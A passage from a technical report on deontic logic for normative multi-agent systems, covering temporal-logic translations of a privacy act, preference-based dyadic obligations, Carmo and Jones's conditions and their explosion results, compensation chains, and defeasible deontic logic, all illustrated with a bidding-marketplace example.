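2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

The act defines personal and medical information so that they do not overlap. Let A be the collection of personal information, B its destruction, C a court order, and D the collection of medical information. The act then sorts cases like this:

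| Case | Status |
|---|---|
| C | compliant |
| no C, no A, no D | compliant |
| no C, A, B | weakly compliant: the agent has compensated for its violation |
| no C, A, no B | violation |
| no C, D | violation |

Weak compliance means the outcome is legal but worse than if the agent had never collected the data. The defence covers only the personal information. Suppose a firm without a court order collects both kinds of information and then destroys the personal information unread. The firm has made up for collecting the personal information, but it never had permission to collect it, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all agreed.

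To translate the act, he reads a prohibition of A as a maintenance obligation, G(¬A). Deontic logic usually defines "permitted" as "not forbidden", so permission to do A becomes ¬G(¬A). In LTL that formula is equivalent to F(A), "A will happen at some time". With ⊗ for a connective that joins a duty to its compensation, the act becomes:

- N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
- N2: C → F(A)
- N3: G(¬A) → G(¬D)
- N4: F(A) → F(D)

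The formula ¬A ⊗ B is true if A never happens, or if A happens and B happens at the same time or later. N3 and N4 are supposed to express the third section of the act, under which D is forbidden if A is forbidden and permitted if A is permitted.

The firm that collects both kinds of information at time 1 and destroys the personal information at time 2, without ever having a court order, is compliant on this test, although it has broken the law on medical information. N1 is true because the destruction compensates for the collection. N2 is true because there is no court order. N3 is true at time 1 because A happens then, so G(¬A) is false and the formula holds whether or not D happens. N4 is true because A and D both happen. All four formulas also hold at every other time.

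The mistake occurs at N3 and N4. Because F(A) stands for "A is permitted", the illegal collection makes A permitted merely by occurring, and this permission lifts the ban on D.

The translation also counts some firms as violators even though they have done nothing wrong or have made up for their violation. If a firm illegally collects personal information, destroys it, and never touches medical information, F(A) is true and F(D) is false, so N4 fails, even though the firm is weakly compliant under the act. A firm that has a court order but never uses it violates N2.

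### The replies from temporal logic

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the paradox comes from the translation, not from LTL. "A is permitted" and "A will happen" mean different things, so a translation that equates them is bound to go wrong. They describe the act with three formulas that do not translate permission at all:

| Runs | Formula |
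|---|---|
| fully compliant | G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)) |
| weakly compliant | F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G(¬C ∧ A → F(B)) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D) |
| violating | F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F(B)))) |

Every run satisfies exactly one of these formulas. The firm's run is violating, because D happens without a court order.

This is enough to show that LTL can distinguish the legal runs from the illegal ones. The formulas have the weakness of any achievement obligation without a deadline, since a firm that has not destroyed its data can always claim it will do so later. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge that a real law would set a time limit. They also suggest that "not read until destroyed" would express the defence better than B does.

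Governatori had already conceded that his paradox shows a fault in one formalisation, not that LTL cannot represent the case. The obvious alternative is to work out by hand which runs are legal and then write formulas that fit them. He doubted its value because a person would already have done the legal reasoning, and because checking a system against norms derived from its own runs will always give a positive answer. The second objection does not apply to the three formulas above, because a model checker can test them against any system.

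The complaint about reasoning by hand is stronger. The act's third section refers to permission to collect personal information, but the formulas refer only to C. This is correct as long as a court order is the only way to get that permission. If the legislature also allowed collection with the person's consent, it would amend the first section and leave the third as it is. Somebody would then have to find and change every formula in which C stood for permission.

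Separate atoms for permission and violation largely solve this problem. Soldà and colleagues treat a permission as explicit evidence that something is not forbidden, which is independent of whether anybody does it. To compute with their logic, they replace "p is obligatory" and "p is forbidden" with new atoms, and they translate one fragment of the result into LTL. They do not discuss the privacy act, but the same device works there:

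- G(perm_A ↔ C)
- G(perm_D ↔ perm_A)
- G(viol_A ↔ A ∧ ¬perm_A)
- G(viol_D ↔ D ∧ ¬perm_D)

At time 1 there is no court order, so perm_A is false. This makes perm_D false too, so both collections are violations. Another formula can let B compensate for viol_A without affecting viol_D. If the law changes to allow collection by consent, the designer only needs to replace C in the first line with "C or consent".

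Some users of LTL need neither kind of atom. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that have already decided to comply with a set of norms. One of these norms requires a rescue robot that enters a room to send a message before it leaves. An LTL formula can describe this behaviour, and the robot complies if its run satisfies the formula. The framework does not express which norms are in force, and it leaves duties that arise from violations to another part of the agent. Even so, the translation into executable rules adds an atom that means "still waiting" for the message, and the robot may not leave while that atom is true.

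Governatori's objection still rules out using F and G as operators for permission and obligation. With separate atoms, LTL provides only the ordering in time, and the designer has to add everything that makes perm_A mean permission. The designer also has to keep the list of grounds complete, since the first formula above implies that only a court order can permit the collection. The full logic of Soldà and colleagues makes this easier, because a designer can add exceptions to its rules later. Testing whether a set of such rules has a model is EXPSPACE-complete, compared with PSPACE-complete for the fragment that translates into LTL.

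Governatori conjectures that a similar paradox arises outside LTL, in any logic where "permitted" means "true in at least one legal state" and states with a compensated violation count as legal. Meyer's definitions had a related fault, since they permitted "stay silent, then withhold". In the privacy act, a separate atom for permission prevents the paradox, because destroying the data can compensate for the violation without changing whether the firm was allowed to collect the data.

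## Conditional obligations and rankings of worlds

Some contrary-to-duty rules involve neither a sequence of events nor a second agent, so a model cannot use time or separate agents to distinguish a broken duty from the duty that applies once it is broken. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, take an example from Prakken and Sergot. There ought to be no dog. If there is a dog, there ought to be a sign, and if there is no dog, there ought to be no sign. There is a dog. Under these rules, a dog with a sign is worse than neither, but better than a dog without a sign. SDL cannot express this ranking because it has only ideal and non-ideal worlds.

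### The best worlds in a context

Dyadic deontic logic uses an obligation operator with two places, so that O(q | p) means "q is obligatory, given p". Bengt Hansson (1969) and David Lewis (1973) interpreted it with a ranking of worlds, and Lennart Åqvist later built a family of logics on this idea. A preference model has a set of worlds and a relation ≥ between them, read "at least as good as". Then

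O(q | p) is true if and only if q is true in all the best worlds where p is true.

The unconditional O(q) is short for O(q | ⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology, so it concerns the best worlds overall. A condition such as "somebody stayed silent" restricts attention to worse worlds, and the conditional obligation concerns the best of those. In Hansson's words, agents have to "make the best out of the sad circumstances".

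In the marketplace, with p for "all agents bid" and q for "a contract is awarded", the bidding norm is O(p), the award norm is O(q | p) and the withholding norm is O(¬q | ¬p). One ranking that makes all three true is this:

| Rank | Outcome | Norms broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all bid, contract awarded | none |
| 2 | all bid, no contract | award norm |
| 3 | someone silent, no contract | bidding norm |
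| 4 | someone silent, contract awarded | bidding norm and withholding norm |

All agents bid in the best world, so O(p) holds. The best world with complete bidding has a contract, and the best world with a silent agent has none, so the other two norms also hold. The ranking is the same from every world, so all three norms remain true in the worlds where an agent stays silent, and the description is consistent.

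It also passes the test of independence. For each sentence there is a model in which that sentence is false and the other three are true:

| False sentence | Ranking from best to worst | Actual world |
|---|---|---|
| bidding norm | ¬p∧¬q, p∧q, p∧¬q, ¬p∧q | someone silent |
| award norm | p∧¬q, p∧q, ¬p∧¬q, ¬p∧q | someone silent |
| withholding norm | p∧q, p∧¬q, ¬p∧q, ¬p∧¬q | someone silent |
| the silence | p∧q, p∧¬q, ¬p∧¬q, ¬p∧q | all bid |

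This works because a duty that holds in one context need not hold in another. The best world overall has a contract, so O(q) is true, but O(q | ¬p) is false. Under a principle in Åqvist's strongest system, G, if r is permitted, whatever else is obligatory remains obligatory given r. The duty to award a contract therefore still holds in the context where everyone bids, since bidding is permitted. The principle does not apply to silence, which is not permitted.

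The ranking can represent further levels of violation. Suppose the marketplace adds a rule that an initiator who awards a contract on incomplete bids must publish the names of the silent agents. The designer splits the lowest rank in two and puts the worlds where the initiator publishes the names above those where it does not. Pigozzi and van der Torre point out that a logic with separate operators for primary and secondary duties would need a third operator for this rule and a fourth for the next level.

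### What the norms leave undecided

The norms don't fully determine the ranking, so the designer must choose the rest. The norms require p∧q to be at the top and ¬p∧¬q to be above ¬p∧q, but p∧¬q can go anywhere below the top. Its position matters if the initiator goes bankrupt and cannot award a contract. Under the first ranking above, O(p | ¬q) is true, so the agents must bid anyway. If p∧¬q is below ¬p∧¬q, it ought to be that at least one agent does not bid.

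A cautious designer might refuse to compare those two outcomes. The result then depends on the definition of "best", for which Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, give two options:

- Under the max rule, a p-world is best if no p-world is strictly better.
- Under the opt rule, a p-world is best if it is at least as good as every p-world.

Under the max rule, both outcomes without a contract are best among the worlds where ¬q is true, so the agents have no duty to bid and no duty not to bid. Under the opt rule, no world is best in that context, so O(r | ¬q) is vacuously true for every r, and the bankrupt initiator's bidders would have a duty to do everything, including the impossible.

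The limit assumption excludes such cases by requiring that every context containing a world contain a best one. Åqvist's weakest system, E, does without it. His system F adds an axiom that corresponds to it:

D*: ◇φ → ¬(O(ψ | φ) ∧ O(¬ψ | φ)).

Duties cannot conflict in any possible context. Lewis rejected the limit assumption because worlds might get better and better without end. That possibility is unlikely to matter to the designer of a marketplace with four outcomes, although the choice between the two rules might.

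### The detachment dilemma

The initiator still needs an instruction. It knows that O(¬q | ¬p) and that somebody stayed silent, but factual detachment is invalid in these logics, so it cannot infer O(¬q) when the best world overall has a contract.

Adding it as an extra rule brings the contradiction back:

1. O(p), by the bidding norm.
2. O(q | p), by the award norm.
3. O(¬q | ¬p), by the withholding norm.
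4. ¬p, the silence.
5. O(q), by deontic detachment from 1 and 2.
6. O(¬q), by factual detachment from 3 and 4.

Lines 5 and 6 contradict D* for the context ⊤. Pigozzi and van der Torre conclude that a logic cannot have both kinds of detachment. Deontic detachment always holds in a preference model. If everyone bids in all the best worlds, those worlds are also the best ones where everyone bids, so the award norm applies to them and O(q) follows.

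In Åqvist's systems, factual detachment would make every fact obligatory, even without deontic detachment. All of these systems contain the axiom O(φ | φ), since the best φ-worlds are φ-worlds. Given ¬p, factual detachment would turn O(¬p | ¬p) into O(¬p), so the silent agent would have had a duty to stay silent.

One answer is to make the duty conditional. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic deontic logic and contrary-to-duty obligations* (1997), read the condition as a context, meaning whatever an agent takes as settled when it decides what to do. Someone deciding how to kill takes the killing as settled, so "kill gently" and "do not kill" belong to different contexts and do not conflict. Likewise, an initiator whose bidding has closed is obliged, given ¬p, to award nothing.

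This is probably enough for a program that has a record of which facts are fixed. But the preference model does not distinguish a settled fact from one that is merely true, so the distinction has to come from outside the logic. For example, a bidder might treat its failure to bid as settled before the deadline. In the context ¬p, it then has no duty to bid, even though it still could.

### Carmo and Jones's contexts

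José Carmo and Andrew Jones put settled facts into the model. In the version of 2013, which Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018), in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, set out in full, each world s has two sets of alternatives. The set av(s) contains the actual versions of s, which we can read as what is still open given what has been settled. The larger set pv(s) contains its potential versions, including those that were open before. A function ob takes a context, which is a set of worlds, and returns the propositions that are obligatory in it. A proposition is also a set of worlds, namely those where it is true. Writing ‖φ‖ for the set of φ-worlds, the obligation operators are:

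- O(ψ | φ) is true if ‖ψ‖ ∈ ob(‖φ‖).
- O_actual(φ) is true at s if ‖φ‖ ∈ ob(av(s)) and φ is false somewhere in av(s).
- O_ideal(φ) is true at s if ‖φ‖ ∈ ob(pv(s)) and φ is false somewhere in pv(s).

The second half of the last two clauses ensures that an agent can violate any actual or ideal duty it has.

Once bidding has closed and an agent has not bid, av(s) contains only the two outcomes with incomplete bidding, while pv(s) contains all four. The initiator has an actual duty to withhold the contract, and O_ideal(p) expresses that everybody should have bid. There is no actual duty to bid, because nobody can fulfil it any more. Different operators therefore express the duties to bid and to withhold, and the logic does not combine them into the pragmatic oddity.

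Everything now depends on the conditions on ob. Carmo and Jones changed these several times between 1997 and 2022. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, collects them, with (c⁻) for a weaker version of (c):

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | ∅ ∉ ob(X) | Nothing impossible is obligatory. |
| (b) | If Y∩X = Z∩X, then Y ∈ ob(X) if and only if Z ∈ ob(X). | Only what a proposition says about the worlds in the context matters. |
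| (c) | If Y ∈ ob(X) and Z ∈ ob(X), then Y∩Z ∈ ob(X). | Two duties in a context combine into one. |
| (c⁻) | As (c), but only if X∩Y∩Z ≠ ∅. | Two duties combine if it is possible to fulfil both. |
| (d) | If Y ⊆ X, Y ∈ ob(X) and X ⊆ Z, then (Z∖X)∪Y ∈ ob(Z). | A duty in a context becomes a duty in any wider context to make "if X, then Y" true. |
| (e) | If Y ⊆ X, Z ∈ ob(X) and Y∩Z ≠ ∅, then Z ∈ ob(Y). | A duty survives in any narrower context where it is still possible to fulfil it. |
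| (f) | If X ∈ ob(Y) and X ∈ ob(Z), then X ∈ ob(Y∪Z). | A duty in each of two contexts is a duty in their union. |
| (g) | If Y ∈ ob(X), Z ∈ ob(Y) and X∩Y∩Z ≠ ∅, then Y∩Z ∈ ob(X). | Duties form chains. |

Condition (e) makes factual detachment work. By the time the initiator has to act, more is settled than that bidding was incomplete. For example, it may be settled that the third bidder was the silent one and that the other two asked for high prices. The actual context is then narrower than ¬p, and by (e), the duty to withhold the contract also holds there.

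### Why a duty must not always survive

Condition (e) is much stronger than the principle in Åqvist's G, which lets a duty survive only in a context that was permitted. Kjos-Hanssen (2017), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones for contrary-to-duty obligations*, proves that (b), (d) and (e) together make nearly anything obligatory after a violation. For the marketplace, the proof runs as follows:

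| Step | Obligatory proposition | Context | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | all worlds | bidding norm |
| 2 | p | p ∨ ¬q | (e) |
| 3 | p ∨ q | all worlds | (d) |
| 4 | p ∨ q | ¬p | (e) |
| 5 | q | ¬p | (b) |

Step 3 adds to p the worlds outside the context of step 2, namely those where somebody stayed silent and the initiator awarded a contract anyway. In step 4, these worlds still make it possible to fulfil the duty. The bidding norm has produced a duty to award a contract when somebody stays silent. Exchanging q and ¬q throughout gives a duty to withhold it. The proof requires only that all four outcomes be possible.

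The 2013 system contains all three conditions. Benzmüller and his co-authors describe it as immune to contrary-to-duty paradoxes such as Chisholm's, and *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) calls it robust in such cases. It is robust in that the marketplace's four sentences remain consistent, because (c⁻) does not combine duties that cannot both be fulfilled. But both the withholding norm and its opposite follow from the bidding norm. The initiator therefore has an actual duty to award the contract and another to withhold it, with no guidance on which to fulfill.

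Carmo and Jones had already replaced (c) with (c⁻) in response to an earlier form of this argument in Kjos-Hanssen's 1996 term paper. The 2017 proof uses neither version, so the replacement does not block it. Their latest system appeared in *Carmo and Jones' logic for contrary-to-duty obligations revised* (2022).

### The gentleman's C

Kjos-Hanssen's 2026 paper derives a milder explosion, which also affects the 2022 system. The derivation does not use (d), so removing that condition would not prevent it. A student can get the grades A, B, C, D and F, from best to worst. Two assumptions seem harmless: given that the grade is A or B, it ought to be A, and given that it is C or D, it ought to be C. The rest follows from (b), (e) and (f):

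| Step | The grade ought to be | Given that it is | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A or B | assumption |
| 2 | C | C or D | assumption |
| 3 | A or C | A or B | 1 and (b) |
| 4 | A or C | C or D | 2 and (b) |
| 5 | A or C | A, B, C or D | 3, 4 and (f) |
| 6 | A or C | B, C or D | 5 and (e) |
| 7 | C | B, C or D | 6 and (b) |

A student who can no longer get an A ought to get a C, although a B is still possible and better. If we add the sensible norm that the grade ought to be B, given that it is B, C or D, the student has two conflicting duties.

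A preference model that ranks the grades from A down to F shows where the argument goes wrong. Step 5 is true because the best of the four grades is A, which satisfies "A or C". In step 6, the best remaining grade is B, which does not satisfy it. "A or C" was obligatory only because of the A, but (e) preserves the obligation after A is ruled out, simply because C is still possible.

In his 2017 paper, Kjos-Hanssen traces the conflict between (d) and (e) to two conceptions of obligation. Let F(X) be the set of ideal worlds in context X. On the first conception, a proposition is obligatory in X if it is true in every world in F(X), even if it is also true in other worlds in X. On the second, it is obligatory only if the worlds in X where it is true are exactly those in F(X). Condition (d) fits only the first conception, and (e) fits only the second.

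Under the second conception, the bidding and award norms in the marketplace cannot both be true. The bidding norm would require both outcomes where everyone bids to be ideal, and by (e) both would remain ideal in the context where everyone bids. The award norm would then be false, because one of these outcomes has no contract.

For the first conception, he proposes weakening (e) to

F(X∩Y) = F(X)∩Y whenever F(X)∩Y ≠ ∅.

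If any of the wider context's ideal worlds remain in a narrower context, they are exactly the narrower context's ideal worlds. If none remain, this condition does not apply, and the narrower context's ideal worlds have to meet a lower standard. Pigozzi and van der Torre attribute the condition to Kenneth Arrow's theory of rational choice and find that it underlies the distinctive axiom of Åqvist's G. The repair therefore comes close to restoring a ranking of worlds.

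Prakken and Sergot held that contrary-to-duty reasoning needs a ranking of worlds, but Carmo and Jones disagreed, holding that the key was the notion of what is settled. Kjos-Hanssen takes a middle position, in which the ranking results from choosing the ideal worlds in each settled context. A designer probably needs both ideas, because the notion of what is settled identifies which facts are fixed and the ranking identifies which remaining outcome is best.

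### One forbidden world

The strongest version of the 1997 system has conditions (a), (b), (c), (d) and (e), with the full (c). Kjos-Hanssen's 2026 paper gives a complete list of its models with finitely many worlds. There are three kinds:

- No proposition is obligatory in any context.
- In every non-empty context, the obligatory propositions are those true throughout it: ob(X) = {Y : ∅ ≠ X ⊆ Y}. No world is forbidden, and nobody can violate anything.
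- One world *a* is forbidden, and the only duty is to avoid it: ob(X) = {Y : X∩Y ≠ ∅ and X∖{a} ⊆ Y}.

Apart from the trivial case with no obligations, every model therefore forbids either one world or none. The marketplace's bidding norm has to exclude both worlds with a silent agent, which no model of this system can do. A designer could forbid the world where somebody stays silent and the initiator awards a contract anyway, but that would make only the withholding norm true, and the bidding and award norms would be false. With three bidders, the bidding norm would have to exclude at least seven worlds, one for each pattern of incomplete bidding.

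The strongest 1997 system is therefore consistent but cannot express an ordinary prohibition that agents can break in more than one way. This limitation is not apparent from any single condition. Kjos-Hanssen also proves that none of the five conditions follows from the other four, so dropping any of them to avoid the limitation would weaken the system.

The classification does not extend to the later systems, which use (c⁻) and have other models. For example, the function that makes every proposition obligatory in every context where it is possible satisfies all the conditions in the table except the full (c). It is an open question whether replacing (c) with (c⁻) in the 1997 system would allow a similar classification. More important for designers, objections to the later systems do not depend on the classification, since the grades example already applies to the most recent one. It remains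 open which smaller sets of conditions would be adequate as a logic of norms.

### What the machines have checked

LogiKEy is a method for defining many logics inside higher-order logic, so that the same provers can be used for all of them. The Isabelle encodings of SDL described earlier use it. Benzmüller and colleagues report in their teaching chapter that the LogiKEy Workbench, its collection of encodings, covers both Åqvist's systems and Carmo and Jones's. In the preference-based encoding, O(ψ | φ) means that every best φ-world is a ψ-world. To replace the max rule with the opt rule, the user changes the definition of "best" and reruns the same tests.

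Parent and Benzmüller used this encoding to check how properties of the ranking relate to axioms. The provers confirmed that the properties yield the axioms but did not confirm the converse. Parent and Benzmüller also answered an open question about the max rule by showing that some sets of formulas that are consistent with a transitive ranking have only infinite models. Failing to find a finite model therefore does not show that a set of norms is inconsistent.

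Benzmüller and colleagues proved by hand that their encoding of Carmo and Jones's 2013 system is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in the logic exactly when its translation follows from the conditions on av, pv and ob. They describe their implementation as the first theorem prover for this logic. They used the model finder Nitpick to confirm that the conditions are consistent. For a few lemmas, external provers found proofs that Isabelle could not reconstruct.

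The consistency check cannot detect an explosion, because a model in which every possible proposition is obligatory would pass it. To find one, a user has to test whether the norms imply some unwanted duty. In the marketplace, for example, the user could test whether the bidding norm alone implies a duty to award a contract after a silence.

Kjos-Hanssen verified all the mathematical claims of the 2026 paper, including the grades example and the classification, in Lean, another proof assistant. This work is separate from LogiKEy, whose own port to Lean covers Gödel's ontological argument. The main argument for the grades result came from closely examining the output of a script he had written for the 1996 term paper in Maple, a computer algebra system.

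A gap in these proofs is now very unlikely. Anyone who wants to deny the duty to get a C has to reject (b), (e), (f) or one of the two assumptions about grades. Lean can't show which of them to reject, but the preference model gives a good reason to reject (e).

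## Rules that name a duty and its compensation

A preference model requires someone to rank the outcomes. People who draft contracts and laws rarely do this explicitly. They write down what an agent must do, then what it must do if it fails, and the order of the clauses expresses the ranking. In *Logic of Violations*, Governatori and Rotolo (2006) represent this order with a logical connective, ⊗, which appeared earlier in this report in the translation of the privacy act.

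### Chains of duties

A norm in this logic has the form

Γ ⇒ a ⊗ b ⊗ c,

where Γ is a set of conditions. When the conditions hold, a is obligatory. If the agent violates a, then b becomes obligatory and makes up for the violation, and c does the same for b. Chains can have any length. They resemble disjunctions, because an agent can satisfy the norm through any of the elements, but the order matters. Classical logic has no way to keep the order, since "a, or if not a then b" is equivalent to "a or b".

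Suppose the marketplace lets a silent bidder make up for its silence with a late bid, and lets it make up for a missing late bid with a fine. The norm for each bidder is

announced ⇒ bid ⊗ late bid ⊗ fine.

Governatori and Rotolo call a state ideal if the agent fulfils the first duty, sub-ideal if the agent violates it but fulfils a later one, and non-ideal if the agent fulfils none of them:

| What the bidder does | Status |
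|---|---|
| bids on time | ideal |
| stays silent, then bids late | sub-ideal: a compensated violation |
| stays silent, does not bid late, pays the fine | sub-ideal: a compensated violation |
| stays silent, does not bid late, does not pay | non-ideal: an uncompensated violation |

The definition gives a late bid and a paid fine the same status, although the chain puts the late bid first. Governatori and Rotolo suggest adding degrees of violation but leave this to future work.

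### Merging separate norms

Drafters often put a duty and its compensation in different clauses. The main inference rule of the logic brings them together:

from Γ ⇒ a and Δ, ¬a ⇒ b, infer Γ, Δ ⇒ a ⊗ b.

If one norm requires a, and another requires b when a fails, the two combine into one chain. The same rule extends existing chains, so Γ ⇒ a ⊗ b and ¬a, ¬b ⇒ c together give Γ ⇒ a ⊗ b ⊗ c.

Another rule shortens chains:

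from Γ ⇒ a ⊗ b and Δ, ¬a ⇒ ¬b, infer Γ, Δ ⇒ a.

If one norm demands a fine after a violation and another forbids the fine, neither counts as compensation and only the original duty remains. A duty that occurs twice in a chain counts only the first time, because an agent that has already violated that duty cannot compensate for anything by fulfilling it.

Merging makes some norms redundant. The chain Γ ⇒ a ⊗ b contains everything in Γ, ¬a ⇒ b, so the user can delete the shorter norm. Governatori and Rotolo call this subsumption. Deletion has to wait until all the chains are complete, since a norm that one chain makes redundant may still be needed to build another.

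In the marketplace, p again stands for "all agents bid" and q for "a contract is awarded". The three norms are ⇒ p, p ⇒ q and ¬p ⇒ ¬q. The bidding norm and the withholding norm merge into

⇒ p ⊗ ¬q,

and the award norm stays as it is. Once somebody has stayed silent, there are two ways for the round to end. If the initiator awards a contract, the state is non-ideal, and if it withholds the contract, the state is sub-ideal. The logic defines what ought to be the case as the smallest consistent addition to the facts that makes the state at least sub-ideal, so the initiator ought to withhold the contract. No contradiction arises, because no rule combines ⇒ p with p ⇒ q into a duty to award. The withholding norm is also independent of the others. Without it the bidding norm would have no compensation, and every round with a silent agent would be non-ideal whatever the initiator did.

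The merged norm prescribes the right action but wrongly treats withholding the contract as compensation for the missing bid. One agent's violation then counts as compensated because another agent did its duty. The result is worse in the gentle murder case, where "do not kill" and "if you kill, kill gently" merge into "do not kill ⊗ kill gently". A gentle murder then has the same status as an offence whose fine has been paid.

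Governatori and Rotolo are equally lenient about conflicts between norms. If one norm requires an agent to bid, another forbids it, and a third sets a fine for not bidding, they regard the conflict as only apparent, because the agent can choose not to bid and pay the fine.

The problem with the merging rule is that it turns every contrary-to-duty obligation into a compensation. *Sequence Semantics for Norms and Obligations* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2016) describes compensatory obligations as a subclass of contrary-to-duty obligations and leaves the merging rule out of its axioms. A designer who uses this version writes a chain only where the later duty compensates for violating the earlier one. In the marketplace, the fine would go into a chain, but the withholding norm would not.

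### From chains to obligations

The 2016 logic also separates norms from the obligations they create. A chain represents a norm, while the operator O represents a duty that is in force. The axiom that connects them, for a chain with n elements and any k smaller than n, is

(a₁ ⊗ … ⊗ aₙ) ∧ ¬a₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬aₖ → O(aₖ₊₁).

If the agent has done none of the first k things, the next one is obligatory. In the semantics, something is obligatory only if a norm makes it so; being true in every legal world is not enough. A state with a compensated violation can therefore be legal without the violation becoming permitted, which avoids the mistake in the translation of the privacy act.

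Governatori and colleagues also consider a stricter axiom, which requires each of the first k elements to have been an actual duty. The two axioms give different results when one norm overrides another. Suppose one norm requires every agent in the marketplace to bid or else pay a fine, while a second requires foreign agents not to bid or else to file a report. The marketplace has decided that the duty to bid prevails, and a foreign agent bids. Under the simpler axiom, the agent must file a report because it did what the second norm first forbids. Under the stricter axiom, it need not, because the ban on bidding was never in force for it. Governatori and colleagues present both as defensible readings, though the stricter one seems closer to how people treat an overridden rule.

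### Translating the chains away

Lang, in *A Reduction in Violation Logic*, asked how much of this could be done without ⊗. His translation replaces each chain with a list of conditional obligations. For three elements it is

O(a) ∧ (¬a → O(b)) ∧ (¬a ∧ ¬b → O(c)).

The target is the classical modal logic E, which consists of propositional logic and a rule that lets logically equivalent formulas replace each other inside O. E is much weaker than SDL and has neither axiom K nor necessitation.

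One of Lang's examples is a rule that forbids parking downtown at weekends and requires anyone who does so to pay a fine. As a chain, the rule is w → (¬p ⊗ f), where p here stands for parking. Its translation is w → (O(¬p) ∧ (p → O(f))). One can derive O(f) from either formula together with w and p.

Lang proves that this always works in what he calls the chain negative fragment, where chains occur as assumptions but not as conclusions. A formula in the fragment is a theorem of the logic with ⊗ exactly when its translation is a theorem of E. The result still holds if one adds the same axioms about O, such as axiom D, to both logics. Designers mostly ask what is obligatory given certain norms and facts, and all such questions belong to the fragment.

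The result makes existing proof systems and the ordinary semantics of E available for reasoning about chains. For the basic logic, deciding whether a formula in the fragment is valid is co-NP-complete, so it is no harder than in classical propositional logic. Lang knew of no earlier decidability results for logics with ⊗. He also shows that several proposed axioms about chains make no difference inside the fragment, so much of the disagreement over which axioms to adopt does not affect which duties an agent has.

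As a device for generating duties, ⊗ is an abbreviation. In the marketplace example, with the withholding norm attached to the bidding norm, the translation yields O(p), ¬p → O(¬q) and p → O(q). This is the SDL encoding with both conditionals outside O, and the award norm still follows from the silence, ¬p. E improves on SDL by not combining O(p) and O(¬q) into a single duty, but this has nothing to do with ⊗.

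The translation loses two things, one of which is the idea of compensation. The chain a ⊗ b has the same translation as the separate norms "a" and "if not a, then b", so the formula does not show whether doing b compensates for violating a. That information is in the definition of a sub-ideal state, but Lang's theorem does not concern that definition.

The other is the logic of chains as objects, which covers questions such as when one norm implies another. The chains a ⊗ ¬a and a ⊗ ¬a ⊗ b create the same duties, because nobody can violate both a and ¬a. Yet the basic logic does not prove that the shorter chain implies the longer. Lang infers that no formula of E can be equivalent to a chain in that logic. With stronger axioms, including the merging rule, every chain becomes equivalent to its translation.

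The theorem holds for most later versions of the logic but not for the original. Lang points out that it fails in any version that treats a ⊗ ¬a as trivially true, as Governatori and Rotolo did in 2006.

### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic handles exceptions by combining ⊗ with rules that hold unless something defeats them. Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo set out a version of it in *A Defeasible Deontic Logic for Pragmatic Oddity* (in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, edited by Liu, Marra and colleagues, 2021).

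A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a priority relation between rules. There are several kinds of rule:

- A strict rule has no exceptions. Whenever its conditions hold, so does its conclusion.
- A defeasible rule supports its conclusion unless a contrary rule gets in the way.
- A defeater can block a conclusion but cannot establish one.

Rules also differ in what they produce. Constitutive rules, like the counts-as rules described earlier, produce facts. Prescriptive rules, written here as ⇒ₒ, produce obligations, and their conclusions can be chains.

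The 2021 paper uses only defeasible rules and defeaters. To prove that q is obligatory, one has to show either that O(q) is among the given facts or that all of the following are true:

1. The facts do not include O(¬q) or ¬O(q).
2. Some defeasible prescriptive rule for q is applicable.
3. Every prescriptive rule for ¬q is either inapplicable or weaker than some applicable rule for q.

A rule is applicable if one has proved all its conditions. To apply the rule to a later element in its chain, one must also have proved that each earlier element was obligatory and that the agent violated it. This is the stricter of the two readings of an overridden norm.

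The logic also has a matching notion of refutation. Refuting O(q) requires showing that the attempt to prove it fails, for example because every rule for q has a refutable condition. A contrary rule stops blocking a conclusion only after one of its conditions has been refuted or a stronger rule has been found.

The marketplace needs three rules:

- bidding: announced ⇒ₒ p
- award: p ⇒ₒ q
- withholding: ¬p ⇒ₒ ¬q

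The facts are that the initiator has announced a task and that somebody stayed silent. The reasoning goes like this:

| Step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | announced | fact |
| 2 | ¬p | fact |
| 3 | O(p) | bidding rule; there is no rule for ¬p |
| 4 | p refuted | its negation is a fact |
| 5 | award rule inapplicable | step 4 |
| 6 | O(¬q) | withholding rule; the only contrary rule is inapplicable |

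The silent agent still had a duty to bid, and the initiator has a duty to withhold the contract. O(q) can't be derived, because the award rule requires that everyone actually bid, and a duty to bid doesn't satisfy it. The logic therefore has factual detachment without deontic detachment. It also has no rule that merges norms into chains, so withholding the contract doesn't compensate for anything.

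Priorities matter when the marketplace adds an exception. Suppose a new rule, urgent ⇒ₒ q, requires the initiator to award urgent tasks even if bids are missing. After a silence, an urgent task makes both this rule and the withholding rule applicable. If the exception has priority, the initiator must award the contract. If neither rule has priority, they block each other and the initiator has no duty either way, which a cautious reasoner would probably want. To lift the ban without creating a duty to award the contract, the marketplace can make the exception a defeater.

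Computing everything that a theory proves or refutes takes time linear in its size, or at most proportional to the number of atoms times the number of rules. This is much faster than in the other logics in this report for which complexity results are known, because rules contain only atoms and their negations, with or without O, and the logic does not reason by cases. Suppose one rule requires the initiator to publish prices when all agents bid, and another requires the same when they do not. Before anyone knows whether all agents bid, neither rule applies, so the initiator has no provable duty to publish, even though it will have one in either case.

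### The pragmatic oddity

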